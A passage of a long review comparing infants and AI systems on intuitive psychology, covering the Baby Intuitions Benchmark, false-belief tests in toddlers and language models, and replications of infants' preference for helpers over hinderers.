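- An action can be a means to an end. An agent that has been fetching a key to remove a barrier should go straight to its goal once the barrier is out of the way.

### One task from start to finish

In the task about objects and places, the agent starts from the same spot in each of eight familiarisation videos and goes to, say, a blue object on the left, ignoring a red one on the right. For the test, the two objects swap places. In the expected ending, the agent takes a new route to the blue object. In the unexpected ending, it takes the old route to the same place as before, where the red object now is.

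The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier videos, so an observer who has learned only the route will be more surprised by the expected ending. An observer who has learned nothing will react equally to both.

The researchers measure infants' surprise by how long they look and networks' surprise by prediction error, as with V-JEPA. A network processes the eight videos and then predicts the test video step by step. It passes a pair if its largest error at any step is higher for the unexpected ending than for the expected one. Random guessing would pass 50% of pairs.

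The networks also receive training that no infant gets, about 28,000 episodes of simpler events in the same animated world. In some, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In others, it repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. To pass the task about objects and places, a network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode. The training episodes never include an unexpected ending, so a network cannot learn to recognise one from them.

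### What 11-month-olds expected

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, tested 11-month-olds over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and an experimenter who did not know which ending was playing recorded how long the infant looked. The researchers first tested 26 infants on two tasks, then 58 infants on all six tasks under a preregistered plan. Each of the six tasks had 47 to 49 infants because not every infant finished every task.

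The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object (p = 0.049) and when it took a detour that was no longer necessary (p = 0.008). The result for objects only just reaches the usual significance threshold, but both effects also appeared in the first experiment.

On the other four tasks, looking times for the two endings did not differ significantly. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that this reflects performance more than competence. The barriers often moved between familiarisation and test, so the infants may have thought that the agent was now somewhere else. The newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, which infants looked at slightly longer, perhaps just because the newcomer was new. The infants had never used a tool like the key, so they may not have understood that it made the barrier disappear. Earlier experiments with simpler arrangements did find several of these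 expectations in infants of around the same age.

The researchers also conclude that infants expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient before. The evidence for this is weak, because infants showed no clear expectation about such agents (p = 0.119). The conclusion depends on this result not differing significantly from the one for efficient agents.

These results don't show that the expectations are innate, because an 11-month-old has been watching people reach for things for most of a year. Woodward traces infants' understanding of goals to their own experience of acting, whereas Spelke attributes it to a core system. There is some evidence that familiarity matters. *The Impact of Action Effects on Infants' Predictive Gaze Shifts* reports that seven-month-olds did not look ahead to the goal of a grasping claw, although infants of the same age in another study did when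 a human hand made almost the same movement. However, the infants in the benchmark applied their expectations to faceless shapes seen from above, which must have been far less familiar than hands.

Slightly older infants also take account of danger. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Ground*, showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. The infants expected the agent to avoid unnecessary danger, and they inferred which goal it preferred from how deep a trench it would jump to reach each one. The agent never fell, so the infants could not have learned from the videos that deep trenches are risky, although most children that age have fallen many times themselves.

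### The first networks

The first three networks learned only from the training episodes. Two predicted the agent's next move and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three scored 95% or more on efficient paths but failed on objects and places. One scored 26%, far enough below chance to show that it had learned the place instead of the object. The other two scored about 48%. They tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was nearer, regardless of what it had chosen before.

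Stojnić and colleagues also compared the overall pattern of surprise across the six tasks. An imaginary observer equally surprised by every ending came closer to the infants than any of the networks did, partly because the infants reacted so little on four of the tasks.

These failures are not evidence for nativism, because the networks had never seen a person, an animal or anything else outside the animated grid.

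### A model with goals and plans built in

In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, by contrast, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) specified in advance what an agent is and had the program work out the details of each one by Bayesian inference.

The program assumes that every agent has its own preferences among objects and its own level of efficiency. It begins with no idea which object an agent prefers. With two objects, its estimate of the chance that the agent will choose the blue one next is

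P(blue) = (1 + times it chose blue) / (2 + total choices)

After the agent has chosen the blue object eight times, the program's estimated probability that blue is the goal is 0.9. If the agent now heads for the red object, the estimate for red rises from 0.1 to nearly 1, and this large revision counts as surprise. If the agent chooses blue again, the estimate for blue rises only from 0.9 to nearly 1.

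To predict movements, the program uses a planner that finds the cheapest route to each possible goal. The probability that the agent makes move a from position s is

π(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s, a′))

where Q is minus the total cost of reaching the goal after making that move, β is the agent's efficiency, and the sum covers all the moves it could make. Suppose there are two moves, one leading to the goal at a cost of 5 and the other at a cost of 7. An agent with a β of 0.8 takes the better one about 83% of the time, while an agent with a β of 0.2 does so about 60% of the time. By watching how direct an agent's paths are, the program can estimate β and adjust what it expects next.

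The program scored between 95% and 99.7% on every task, but the researchers had supplied nearly everything the tasks require. They built in the assumptions that agents pursue objects, that each agent has separate preferences, and that agents rule out objects they cannot reach. They also gave it the rules for barriers, keys and locks, and the exact position and identity of everything on the grid, so it did not have to interpret images. (They report that a version working from 3D images did about as well on a related test.) Finally, they tuned the program's measure of surprise on 220 artificial episodes much like the test. Some of these episodes were implausible, whereas the networks' training included no implausible episodes.

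This is good evidence that goals, preferences and planning are enough to explain the expectations the benchmark describes, but it is little evidence of where infants get those expectations. The program also passes four tasks on which infants showed no clear expectation, so it behaves more like the infants described in earlier research than like the ones who took this test.

Infants may be able to pass the task about objects and places with less than the program has, because expecting agents to keep pursuing their goals would be enough. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012), Hernik and Southgate found that infants expect an agent to keep pursuing its earlier goal when new options appear, even without evidence that it prefers that goal to the new options.

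### Networks with different designs

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a small video transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to each other, on frames from the standard training episodes. They helped it a little by giving it only the three patches of each frame that had changed most and by training it to predict the agent's position as well as the next frame.

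In *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) gave their network, IRENE, a list of everything in the scene instead of pictures. The list included each item's type (such as "agent"), position, colour and shape, and the spatial relations between items. This gave IRENE much more to start with, but it still had to learn from the training episodes how agents behave.

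The table compares the scores. All the networks use the largest error as their measure of surprise, while the Bayesian program uses its own measure.

| Expectation | Infants | First networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals are objects | Yes | 26–48% | 81% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Goals belong to individuals | Unclear | 48–50% | 49% | 75% | 99% |
| Unreachable goals | Unclear | 74–82% | 86% | 86% | 99.7% |
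| Efficient paths | Yes | 95–99.5% | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Inefficient agents | Unclear | 50–74% | 34% | 86% | 97% |
| Means to an end | Unclear | 67–80% | 85% | 72% | 98.5% |

The video transformer is the only network that did well on both tasks the infants passed. Nobody gave it the idea of a goal, and its architecture is a general one, so its success is modest evidence that a network can learn from examples to expect agents to pursue objects. The architecture also mattered, since the first networks were trained on the same episodes and failed.

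Its errors on other tasks show how narrow the learning was. Whenever a training episode included a key, the key was next to the agent. In the test it was usually far away, yet in 47% of cases the network gave some probability to the agent reaching it in one step. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish towards the end of the video even though nobody had used the key. Hein and Diepold suggest that more varied experience, including a chance to interact with things, might prevent such shortcuts.

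IRENE was told which shape was the agent, yet it scored no better than chance on objects and places. Its best-known success is a 75% score on the task testing whether goals belong to individuals. Bortoletto and colleagues take this to show that IRENE connects preferences with particular agents, but the task's two endings show different agents, so a network could pass by making larger prediction errors about familiar agents in general. A cut-down version of IRENE that received only the relations between neighbouring items scored 98% on this task but below 40% on efficient paths. A network that predicts agents' movements so poorly probably has not understood what each agent wants.

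The 75% score depended on both the training data and the model's design. It fell by about 25 points, to roughly chance, when the researchers left out either the training episodes with two agents or those with a choice between objects. It also fell to chance when they kept all the episodes but replaced IRENE's transformer with an older kind of network.

### What is known about newer models

All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and they learned only from the benchmark's own data. The video transformer, for example, has fewer than 800,000 parameters. There seem to be no published scores on the benchmark for the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, so the early failures are not a good guide to what machines can do now.

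The closest recent evidence compares models with people who answer questions, not with infants. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 common-sense experiments, many about other people's minds. They measured how closely each model's average answers followed people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on text, 0.58 on pictures and 0.43 on video, while agreement among people was above 0.9 in each case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, so reasoning about agents does not seem to be its weakest area.

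Many of the questions have no right answer, so a low match doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Models may also do poorly on video because they have trouble with basic visual perception. *BabyVision* (2026) reports a large gap between multimodal models and people on 388 questions about basic visual skills. If such a model failed the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, it might have lost track of the shapes rather than misunderstood their goals. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) avoids this problem by turning classic experiments with infants and children into text tasks for small language models trained on child-like input. But describing a scene in words requires stating who the agent is and what it did, which an infant must work out by watching.

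If a large multimodal model passed the benchmark, it would be hard to tell how much it had learned from watching, because these models are also trained on many written descriptions of what people want and how they get it. Their training data may even include accounts of the experiment itself. Given only the materials from 175 experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the exact paper behind 29 of them, although its answers were not reliably closer to people's when its guess at the title was more accurate.

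## False-belief tasks in toddlers and language models

The shapes in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are never mistaken about where things are, so a viewer can predict their actions from their goals alone. People are often mistaken, and then they act on their beliefs instead of the facts. Psychologists use the *false-belief task* to find out at what age children understand this.

In the best-known false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look for it? Adults choose the basket, and most three-year-olds choose the box. The task only works if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

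Children usually pass false-belief tasks at about four. At around the same time, they start to explain people's past mistakes by what those people believed, and to talk spontaneously about differing beliefs, as Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*. For years these findings supported a simple account in which preschoolers first understand what people see and want, and only later understand that a belief can be false.

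Another possibility is that younger children already understand Sally's mistake but can't show it, because the test also requires them to follow the story, work out what the experimenter is asking and hold back what they know about the marble. If so, a test without words might reveal the ability at a much younger age.

### Tests without words

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported such a test with 15-month-olds. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, each of the 56 infants watched an actor play with a toy slice of watermelon and hide it in a green box rather than a yellow one. In the critical condition, the slice then moved to the yellow box while the actor was behind closed doors. When she came back, infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the slice was, than if she reached into the green one. They seemed to expect her to act on her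 false belief.

In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra measured where two-year-olds looked before an actor moved. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet bear puts a ball in one of the boxes, a light and a sound come on, and the woman reaches through the window above that box. After two rounds, the light and sound should prompt a child to look at the window she is about to use.

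In the test, a ringing phone distracts the woman and she turns away. There are two conditions:

- The puppet moves the ball from the left box to the right box while she watches, then takes it away behind her back. She should think it is on the right.
- The puppet does all of this behind her back. She should think the ball is still on the left.

The ball's last hiding place is on the right in both conditions, so a child who always looks there will be correct in only one. The ball has also left the scene, so its real location can't attract the child's attention. The researchers tested 36 children and included 20 in the analysis, most of whom looked at the window that matched the woman's belief. Later versions of the test produced similar results in apes and monkeys.

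Nativists saw the importance of these findings at once. In *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies*, Leslie (2005) wrote that the watermelon result, if correct, gave dramatic new support to the idea that concepts such as belief come from a specialised brain mechanism that matures in the second year of life. On this view, the mechanism is innate even though it isn't working at birth. The poverty argument seems strong here, because nobody can see a belief and few parents explain beliefs to a baby.

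However, one simpler explanation is that infants had noticed that people look for things where they last saw them, which requires no understanding of belief. In Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief even to a newcomer who had no way of acquiring it. Beliefs belong to individuals, so these infants were not relying on a mature understanding of belief.

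### The replications

Kampis and her co-authors, including Southgate and Csibra, repeated the 2007 experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest, using the original films almost unchanged. After exclusions for inattention and technical errors, 90 children remained. In the second practice round, where the woman knew where the ball was, 49 of the 90 looked first to the correct side. Only 22 of those 49 looked to the correct side in the false-belief test, which is no better than guessing.

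The practice result is the more damaging of the two. If children don't anticipate what the woman will do even when she has made no mistake, the test can't measure whether they understand mistakes. Kampis and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but they accept that the 2007 experiment is no longer evidence of that understanding.

Other replication attempts had similar results. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) reports two failed attempts to reproduce the 2007 result, the first with 48 children and the second with 78. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) cites a survey by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished studies, in which failed and partial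 replications outnumbered successful ones.

Attempts to replicate the watermelon experiment have done little better. Powell and her co-authors ran two versions with infants of about 18 months, changing some of the procedure but using far larger samples than the original. The infants showed no clear expectation about where the actor would reach.

The same team had more success with a task in which children help someone. An experimenter puts a toy tiger in one of two boxes and leaves. A second experimenter moves it to the other box and locks both. The first experimenter returns and tugs at the box where she left the tiger. Of 94 infants, 59 went first to the box that now held it, as though they understood that she wanted the toy and was looking in the wrong place. But they could have chosen that box by realising only that she didn't know where the tiger was, without attributing a particular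 belief to her. Powell and colleagues also didn't test what infants do when the first experimenter has seen the tiger move. They suggest that 18-month-olds may keep track of who knows what without consistently representing what a mistaken person believes.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiments together, tested this more basic ability. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The team included Baillargeon and Southgate as well as researchers whose replications had failed. Zimmer, also on the team, includes the full manuscript in the dissertation.

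The participants watched films in which a cartoon bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two lower exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear then enters the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds. During that time, an eye-tracker recorded which exit the participant watched. In four practice films, both toddlers and adults tended to look at the exit beside the mouse's box, so they expected the bear to pursue its goal.

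In the test films, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear sees both moves. In the ignorance condition, it sees the mouse enter the tunnel but misses everything after that. Viewers who take account of what the bear has seen should look at the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition than in the ignorance condition.

The study's statistical estimates imply that adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and 38% when it didn't (counting only time spent looking at the two exits). For toddlers, the figures were about 56% and 66%, the reverse of the adult pattern. The evidence for this reversal was strong for looking time but weak for which exit toddlers looked at first. The older toddlers did no better than the younger ones.

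The obvious explanation in terms of competence is that toddlers don't take account of what others know, so they expect the bear to go where they saw the mouse go. This explains why they looked at the mouse's exit in both conditions, but not why they looked at it more when the bear didn't know where the mouse had gone, because a child with no concept of knowledge should respond to both films in the same way.

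On the performance reading, toddlers understand the difference between knowing and not knowing, but this test failed to reveal it. The film is demanding because they have to watch the mouse change boxes and notice whether the bear is watching. Adults looked back and forth between the two animals nearly twice as often as toddlers, who mostly watched the mouse. If toddlers never checked on the bear, they couldn't use what it had seen. However, toddlers who looked back and forth more often did no better, which counts against this explanation.

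The researchers also suggest that toddlers in the knowledge condition may have been bored, since they had already seen four similar chases by the first test. Or they may have understood the bear's ignorance so well that they expected the mouse to give itself away and keep the game going. The data don't directly support this second suggestion, and it is hard to refute because it allows toddlers to fail by understanding too much.

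The performance reading seems somewhat more likely, because another of Powell's experiments fully replicated earlier evidence that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance. Zimmer also found that 27-month-olds distinguish "know" from "think" and favour the speaker who knows. But a test that may have overloaded toddlers is not evidence that they understand false beliefs. Testing more toddlers would not have helped much. As McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a larger sample makes an average more precise but does not show what a look means.

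Some psychologists still think that the right test would show that toddlers understand false beliefs. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reasonably points out that even adults seldom care what a stranger believes about an object. It reports that toddlers do take false beliefs into account when they judge whether someone means well.

*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* reports a more puzzling result, using pupil widening as a sign of surprise. Nine-month-olds seemed to expect a hidden object to reappear where another person wrongly believed it to be, while 18-month-olds expected it where it really was. The younger infants may have been influenced by the other person's view without recognising it as someone else's, which is almost the opposite of understanding a false belief.

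### The first claims about language models

Language models can take the spoken version of the task, since it consists entirely of words. The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 new tasks and tested 11 models. Each task contained a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character was not mistaken, and versions of all four with the answers reversed. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly for all eight stories. The oldest models solved none, two versions of GPT-3.5 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75% in June 2023, about as many as six-year-old children would. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

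Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that GPT-3.5's performance was fragile. In one standard story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam reads the label but can't see inside, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent and stated that Sam could see what was inside. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believed it was full of chocolate.

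In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could usually work out that the speaker didn't know, but tended not to commit to that conclusion.

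### A story and its altered version

These results come from models that are now several generations old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) runs similar tests on models from 2025 that reason before they answer. It uses new stories written on the same principles as Ullman's, because his were on the internet and might have been in the training data.

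In the standard false-belief story, Adu and Lin are in a room with a flower, a suitcase and a chest. Adu puts the flower in the chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to the suitcase and then goes out too. When Adu comes back, he will look for the flower in the chest, because he left it there, doesn't know that Lin moved it and can't see into the suitcase.

In the altered story, Adu puts the flower *on* the chest, and Lin moves it *onto* the suitcase. Everything else stays the same. The flower is in plain view when Adu walks in, so he should see it on the suitcase at once. The story still has the form of the Sally and Anne task, but Adu no longer has a reason to be mistaken.

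Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini were nearly perfect on standard Sally-Anne stories. All four failed the altered story completely, answering that Adu would look on the chest. Claude's summary of its reasoning identified the story as a classic false-belief task. When Adu instead put the flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moved it to an aquarium, GPT-5 earned half marks and the other three models failed.

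De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two alterations are hard because the reader has to picture the room. That may be part of the reason, but the models did much better with another see-through container, a shoe box with toys inside and a misleading label. That story states that one can see what is inside, while the two stories about the flower leave the reader to infer it. The models seem able to use the fact that something is visible when they are told it, but they don't infer it on their own. The car wash question exposed much the same failing.

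The altered flower story is not entirely fair, though. It states that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and the question is where he will "look for" the flower, which suggests that he can't see it. Someone who imagines Adu at the moment he opens the door could sensibly answer "on the chest". No people took the test, so we don't know how many would give that answer.

Reasoning did help with the other alterations. On the remaining ten questions, Claude scored 100% with thinking on and 70% with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it himself and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake now believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had just put the toys in. De Haan and his co-authors conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable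 at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of social understanding. This example fits that conclusion well, but the evidence is thin because there was only one story for each alteration.

### True beliefs, conversations and actions

Like the car wash question, a false-belief story needs a counterpart with the opposite answer. In the counterpart, the character is not mistaken, for instance because she watched the object move. De Haan and his co-authors collected results from other researchers who had asked both kinds of question about reworded Sally and Anne stories. The last column of the table comes from FANToM, a test in which people join and leave a conversation, so some of them miss part of it. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question about it correctly.

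| | False belief | True belief | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 11.1% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 44.4% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 37.9% |

o3-mini was almost perfect on the false-belief questions and GPT-4o did poorly, but GPT-4o did better than o3-mini on the true-belief questions. The reasoning models often attributed false beliefs to characters who had true ones, while GPT-4o tended to assume that characters knew the truth. Longer reasoning made this worse for o3-mini, whose true-belief score fell from 65.5% at low effort to 28.5% at high effort, but o1's score rose from 37% to 49%.

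People may have a weaker form of the same bias. Adults in ManyBabies 2 looked more at the exit beside the empty box, as if they expected the ignorant bear to choose wrongly, even though a bear that doesn't know which box is empty has no reason to prefer either one.

On conversations, the best reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o but still failed more than half the time. Under this strict scoring, a model fails if it gets even one question wrong in a long series. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would do.

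Answering a question about a belief is also easier than using the belief to predict what someone will do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* gives an example from work by Gu and colleagues. In a supermarket, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips in it and walks to the cashier. Models correctly answer that Mary doesn't know about the mould. But when asked whether she will pay for the chips or report them, they often answer that she will report them, even though it follows from the first answer that she will pay.

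Models can also struggle to infer goals from behaviour. On MMToM-QA, a test about people looking for things at home, o1 at high effort answered 95% of the questions about beliefs correctly but only 59% of those about goals. Children understand a good deal about goals before they understand false beliefs. The two kinds of question may not be equally difficult, but the contrast suggests that models don't reach their answers about beliefs the way children do.

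### A general ability or a familiar story

The models' training data certainly included stories of this kind. Psychologists have published versions since 1983, and textbooks explain the answer. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a common worry that apparent success may come from shallow shortcuts instead of stable reasoning about mental states. A model might have learned that when a character leaves the room and an object is moved, the answer is the object's original location.

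To rule this out, researchers would need to give models and people the same new pairs of stories, differing only in what the character can see or hear. The model would also have to predict correctly what the character will do. None of the studies described here meets all of these conditions. Kosinski's tasks included matched controls, but the stories were rather uniform and the questions were about what characters would think or find. De Haan and his co-authors used new stories but did not compare the results with people's answers.

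In 2024, Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang found that a simple classifier could detect from a language model's internal activity whether a character in a short story held a true or false belief. Altering that activity changed the model's answers, so the model was using the information. A year later, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced part of the process in a Llama model. As it reads, the model links each character to an object and the object's state. When asked about a character's belief, it uses these links to retrieve what that character should believe.

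A shortcut based on the order of events would not need such links, so this is evidence that models do more than recognise a familiar plot. But the stories in the Llama experiment state outright whether one character can see what another is doing. The models in the flower story failed at an earlier step, working out from the scene what Adu could see. A network may be good at tracking who knows what and still misjudge what a character can see.

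### What models are supposed to lack

The experiments that seemed to show that infants understand false beliefs have mostly failed to replicate, and the newer ones leave open what infants understand. Infants may still have this ability, but the evidence is now too weak to support the claim that language models lack an understanding of false beliefs that even babies have.

Four-year-olds are a better standard because there is strong evidence that they understand false beliefs, and they and the models can take the same spoken test. The models of 2025 pass easily on the standard stories. A critic can reply that they pass because they have read many of these stories, whereas a child succeeds with a story she has never heard. That is a fair point about how the ability was acquired, but it would be stronger if someone tested four-year-olds on the story with the flower on the chest.

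Doubts about whether infants understand false beliefs also weaken the poverty argument. A 15-month-old has had little opportunity to learn about beliefs, but a four-year-old has spent years among people who say "I thought it was in the kitchen" and "she doesn't know yet". Kampis and her co-authors mention studies in which deaf children who grew up with little access to language performed differently from hearing children on looking tests of false belief. We would expect this if children learn about beliefs partly from conversation, although these tests are of the same kind as the one that failed to replicate.

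Nativists can still argue that conversation would teach nothing to a child who had no concept of belief to attach the words to. Language models don't refute this, since they learn from people who already have the concept. But nativists can no longer support this argument with infants who pass false-belief tests before they can talk. The evidence that infants understand goals is stronger, so an understanding of goals is a better candidate for something a baby has and a machine might lack.

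## Infants' preference for helpers over hinderers

An infant who understands that a character wants to reach the top of a hill may also notice whether someone else helps it or gets in its way. Some psychologists think that infants also like the helper more, and that adult morality grows out of this early preference. If they are right, a child starts with a basis for morality that a machine would have to learn from its data.

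### The hill experiment

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, put on a puppet show for infants of six and ten months. The characters were coloured shapes with plastic eyes. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, describes the show in detail:

1. The Climber, a red circle whose eyes point uphill, starts at the bottom of a hill. It climbs a gentle slope easily and stops on a landing below a steep one.
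2. It tries the steep slope twice, getting a third of the way up and then two-thirds. It slows down as it climbs and speeds up as it comes back, as though it were struggling and then falling.
3. On the third try, another shape steps in. In one event, the Helper comes from below and bumps the Climber up to the top, where the Climber bounces for several seconds as though pleased. In the other, the Hinderer comes from above and bumps the Climber down, and the Climber rolls end over end to the bottom.
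4. The two events alternate until the infant loses interest. An experimenter then holds out the Helper and the Hinderer and notes which one the infant reaches for.

All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the Helper. Infants also preferred the Helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to the Hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. In a control condition, the Climber was a block without eyes that never moved by itself. One shape pushed it up the hill and another pushed it down. Infants chose the two shapes equally often, so a liking for upward movement doesn't explain their preference for the Helper.

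The paper suggested that this ability may be the foundation of moral thought, and that its early appearance supports the view that it is a biological adaptation. The researchers, quoted by Goldman in Scientific American, connected a reach for a puppet with morality because neither shape had done anything to the infants. The infants were therefore judging as unaffected third parties, which the researchers considered one component of a genuine moral judgment. Hamlin's *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2013) argued for an "innate moral core" that lasts throughout life and limits how experience can shape a person's morality.

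This is the simple form of the poverty of the stimulus argument, and its main premise is the infants' age. But a six-month-old has spent much of her waking life with people who fetch things she can't reach, and she could have learned to like helpers from that experience.

### The bouncing Climber

In 2012 Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that the Climber bounced only in the helping event, so infants may have chosen the Helper simply because they enjoy bouncing. They made their own puppets and varied when the Climber bounced. When it bounced at the bottom of the hill after the Hinderer had pushed it down, ten-month-olds preferred the Hinderer. When it bounced in both events, the infants chose at random.

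Hamlin replied that infants might not have realised that Scarf's Climber wanted to reach the top, because gravity pulled its loose pupils downhill and it spent much of the show looking at the bottom of the hill. To test this, she showed films of the puppets to 98 infants aged six to eleven months. When the Climber's eyes were fixed uphill, 20 of 24 infants chose the Helper if the Climber bounced, and 19 of 25 chose the Helper if it didn't bounce. When the Climber had loose eyes and bounced, 12 of 25 infants chose the Helper in Hamlin's new films and 9 of 24 did in Scarf's films.

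In these experiments, infants' preference depended on whether the Climber looked towards the top, which suggests that they were responding to its goal. Bouncing was neither necessary for the preference nor enough to produce it. This is a good answer to Scarf, but it came from the laboratory that had reported the original effect, and other laboratories were having less success.

### Replications and ManyBabies 4

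Hamlin and Wynn also reported that 75% of nine-month-olds chose the Helper after a different show, in which a puppet tries to open a box to get a toy. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce this result and found no preference for the Helper either time.

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment. They used animations from Hamlin's laboratory, sent her recordings of their practice sessions, and began the experiment only after she confirmed that their procedure was close enough to hers. Of 32 infants, 16 chose the Helper. They also describe a 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian, which combined 26 published and unpublished studies of infants' preferences for kind or fair characters. On average,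 64% of infants chose the better-behaved character, and 63% did in studies of helping and hindering. Margoni and Surian warned that negative results may have gone unpublished. They also found that experiments by Hamlin and her collaborators tended to produce larger effects than those by independent laboratories.

ManyBabies 4 was meant to measure how large the effect is. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), has Hamlin as senior author. Under a preregistered plan, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 remained after exclusions. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the Helper. In the non-social condition, with an inanimate object in place of the Climber, 55.85% chose the shape that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or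 from the other.

If about half of the 567 infants were in each condition, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. For this version of the experiment, that rules out both the original 93% and the 63% from the meta-analysis. The researchers excluded 44% of the infants they tested, compared with about a third in Hamlin's 2015 experiments, but there is no obvious reason why the excluded infants would have been more likely to prefer the Helper.

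### Why the large study may have missed a real effect

Reinecke (2025) mentions in *Are babies moral blank slates?* that ManyBabies 4 replaced the live puppets with a video of digital characters. Results from the hill experiment give some support to this change as an explanation for the ManyBabies 4 results. Schlingloff and colleagues report the animation results from Hamlin's laboratory.

| | Age | Format | Chose the Helper |
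|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 6 and 10 months | Live puppets | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Hamlin, original films | 6–11 months | Filmed puppets | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Hamlin, no bounce | 6–11 months | Filmed puppets | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Hamlin's laboratory | 8 months | Animation | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Hamlin's laboratory | 10 months | Animation | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Hamlin's laboratory | Over 12 months | Animation | 23 of 32 (72%) |
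| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | Animation | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| ManyBabies 4 | 5.5–10.5 months | Digital video | 49% |

Infants chose the Helper nearly as often after watching filmed puppets as after watching live ones, so the screen itself was not the problem. They chose the Helper less often after watching animations, with 75 of 128 infants (59%) doing so before ManyBabies 4. Perhaps infants find it harder to see an animated circle as someone with a goal, or to recognise the figure an experimenter holds out as a character from the video. But the experiments with animations are also more recent and had somewhat larger samples, and early small studies often overstate an effect. The meta-analysis found no difference between live shows and video.

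Age doesn't explain the discrepancy with the original experiment, because ManyBabies 4 covered the same ages and found no preference at any of them. Lucca and her co-authors allow that the preference may develop later than psychologists had thought. A later preference would be much weaker evidence for nativism, since older infants have had more time to learn it.

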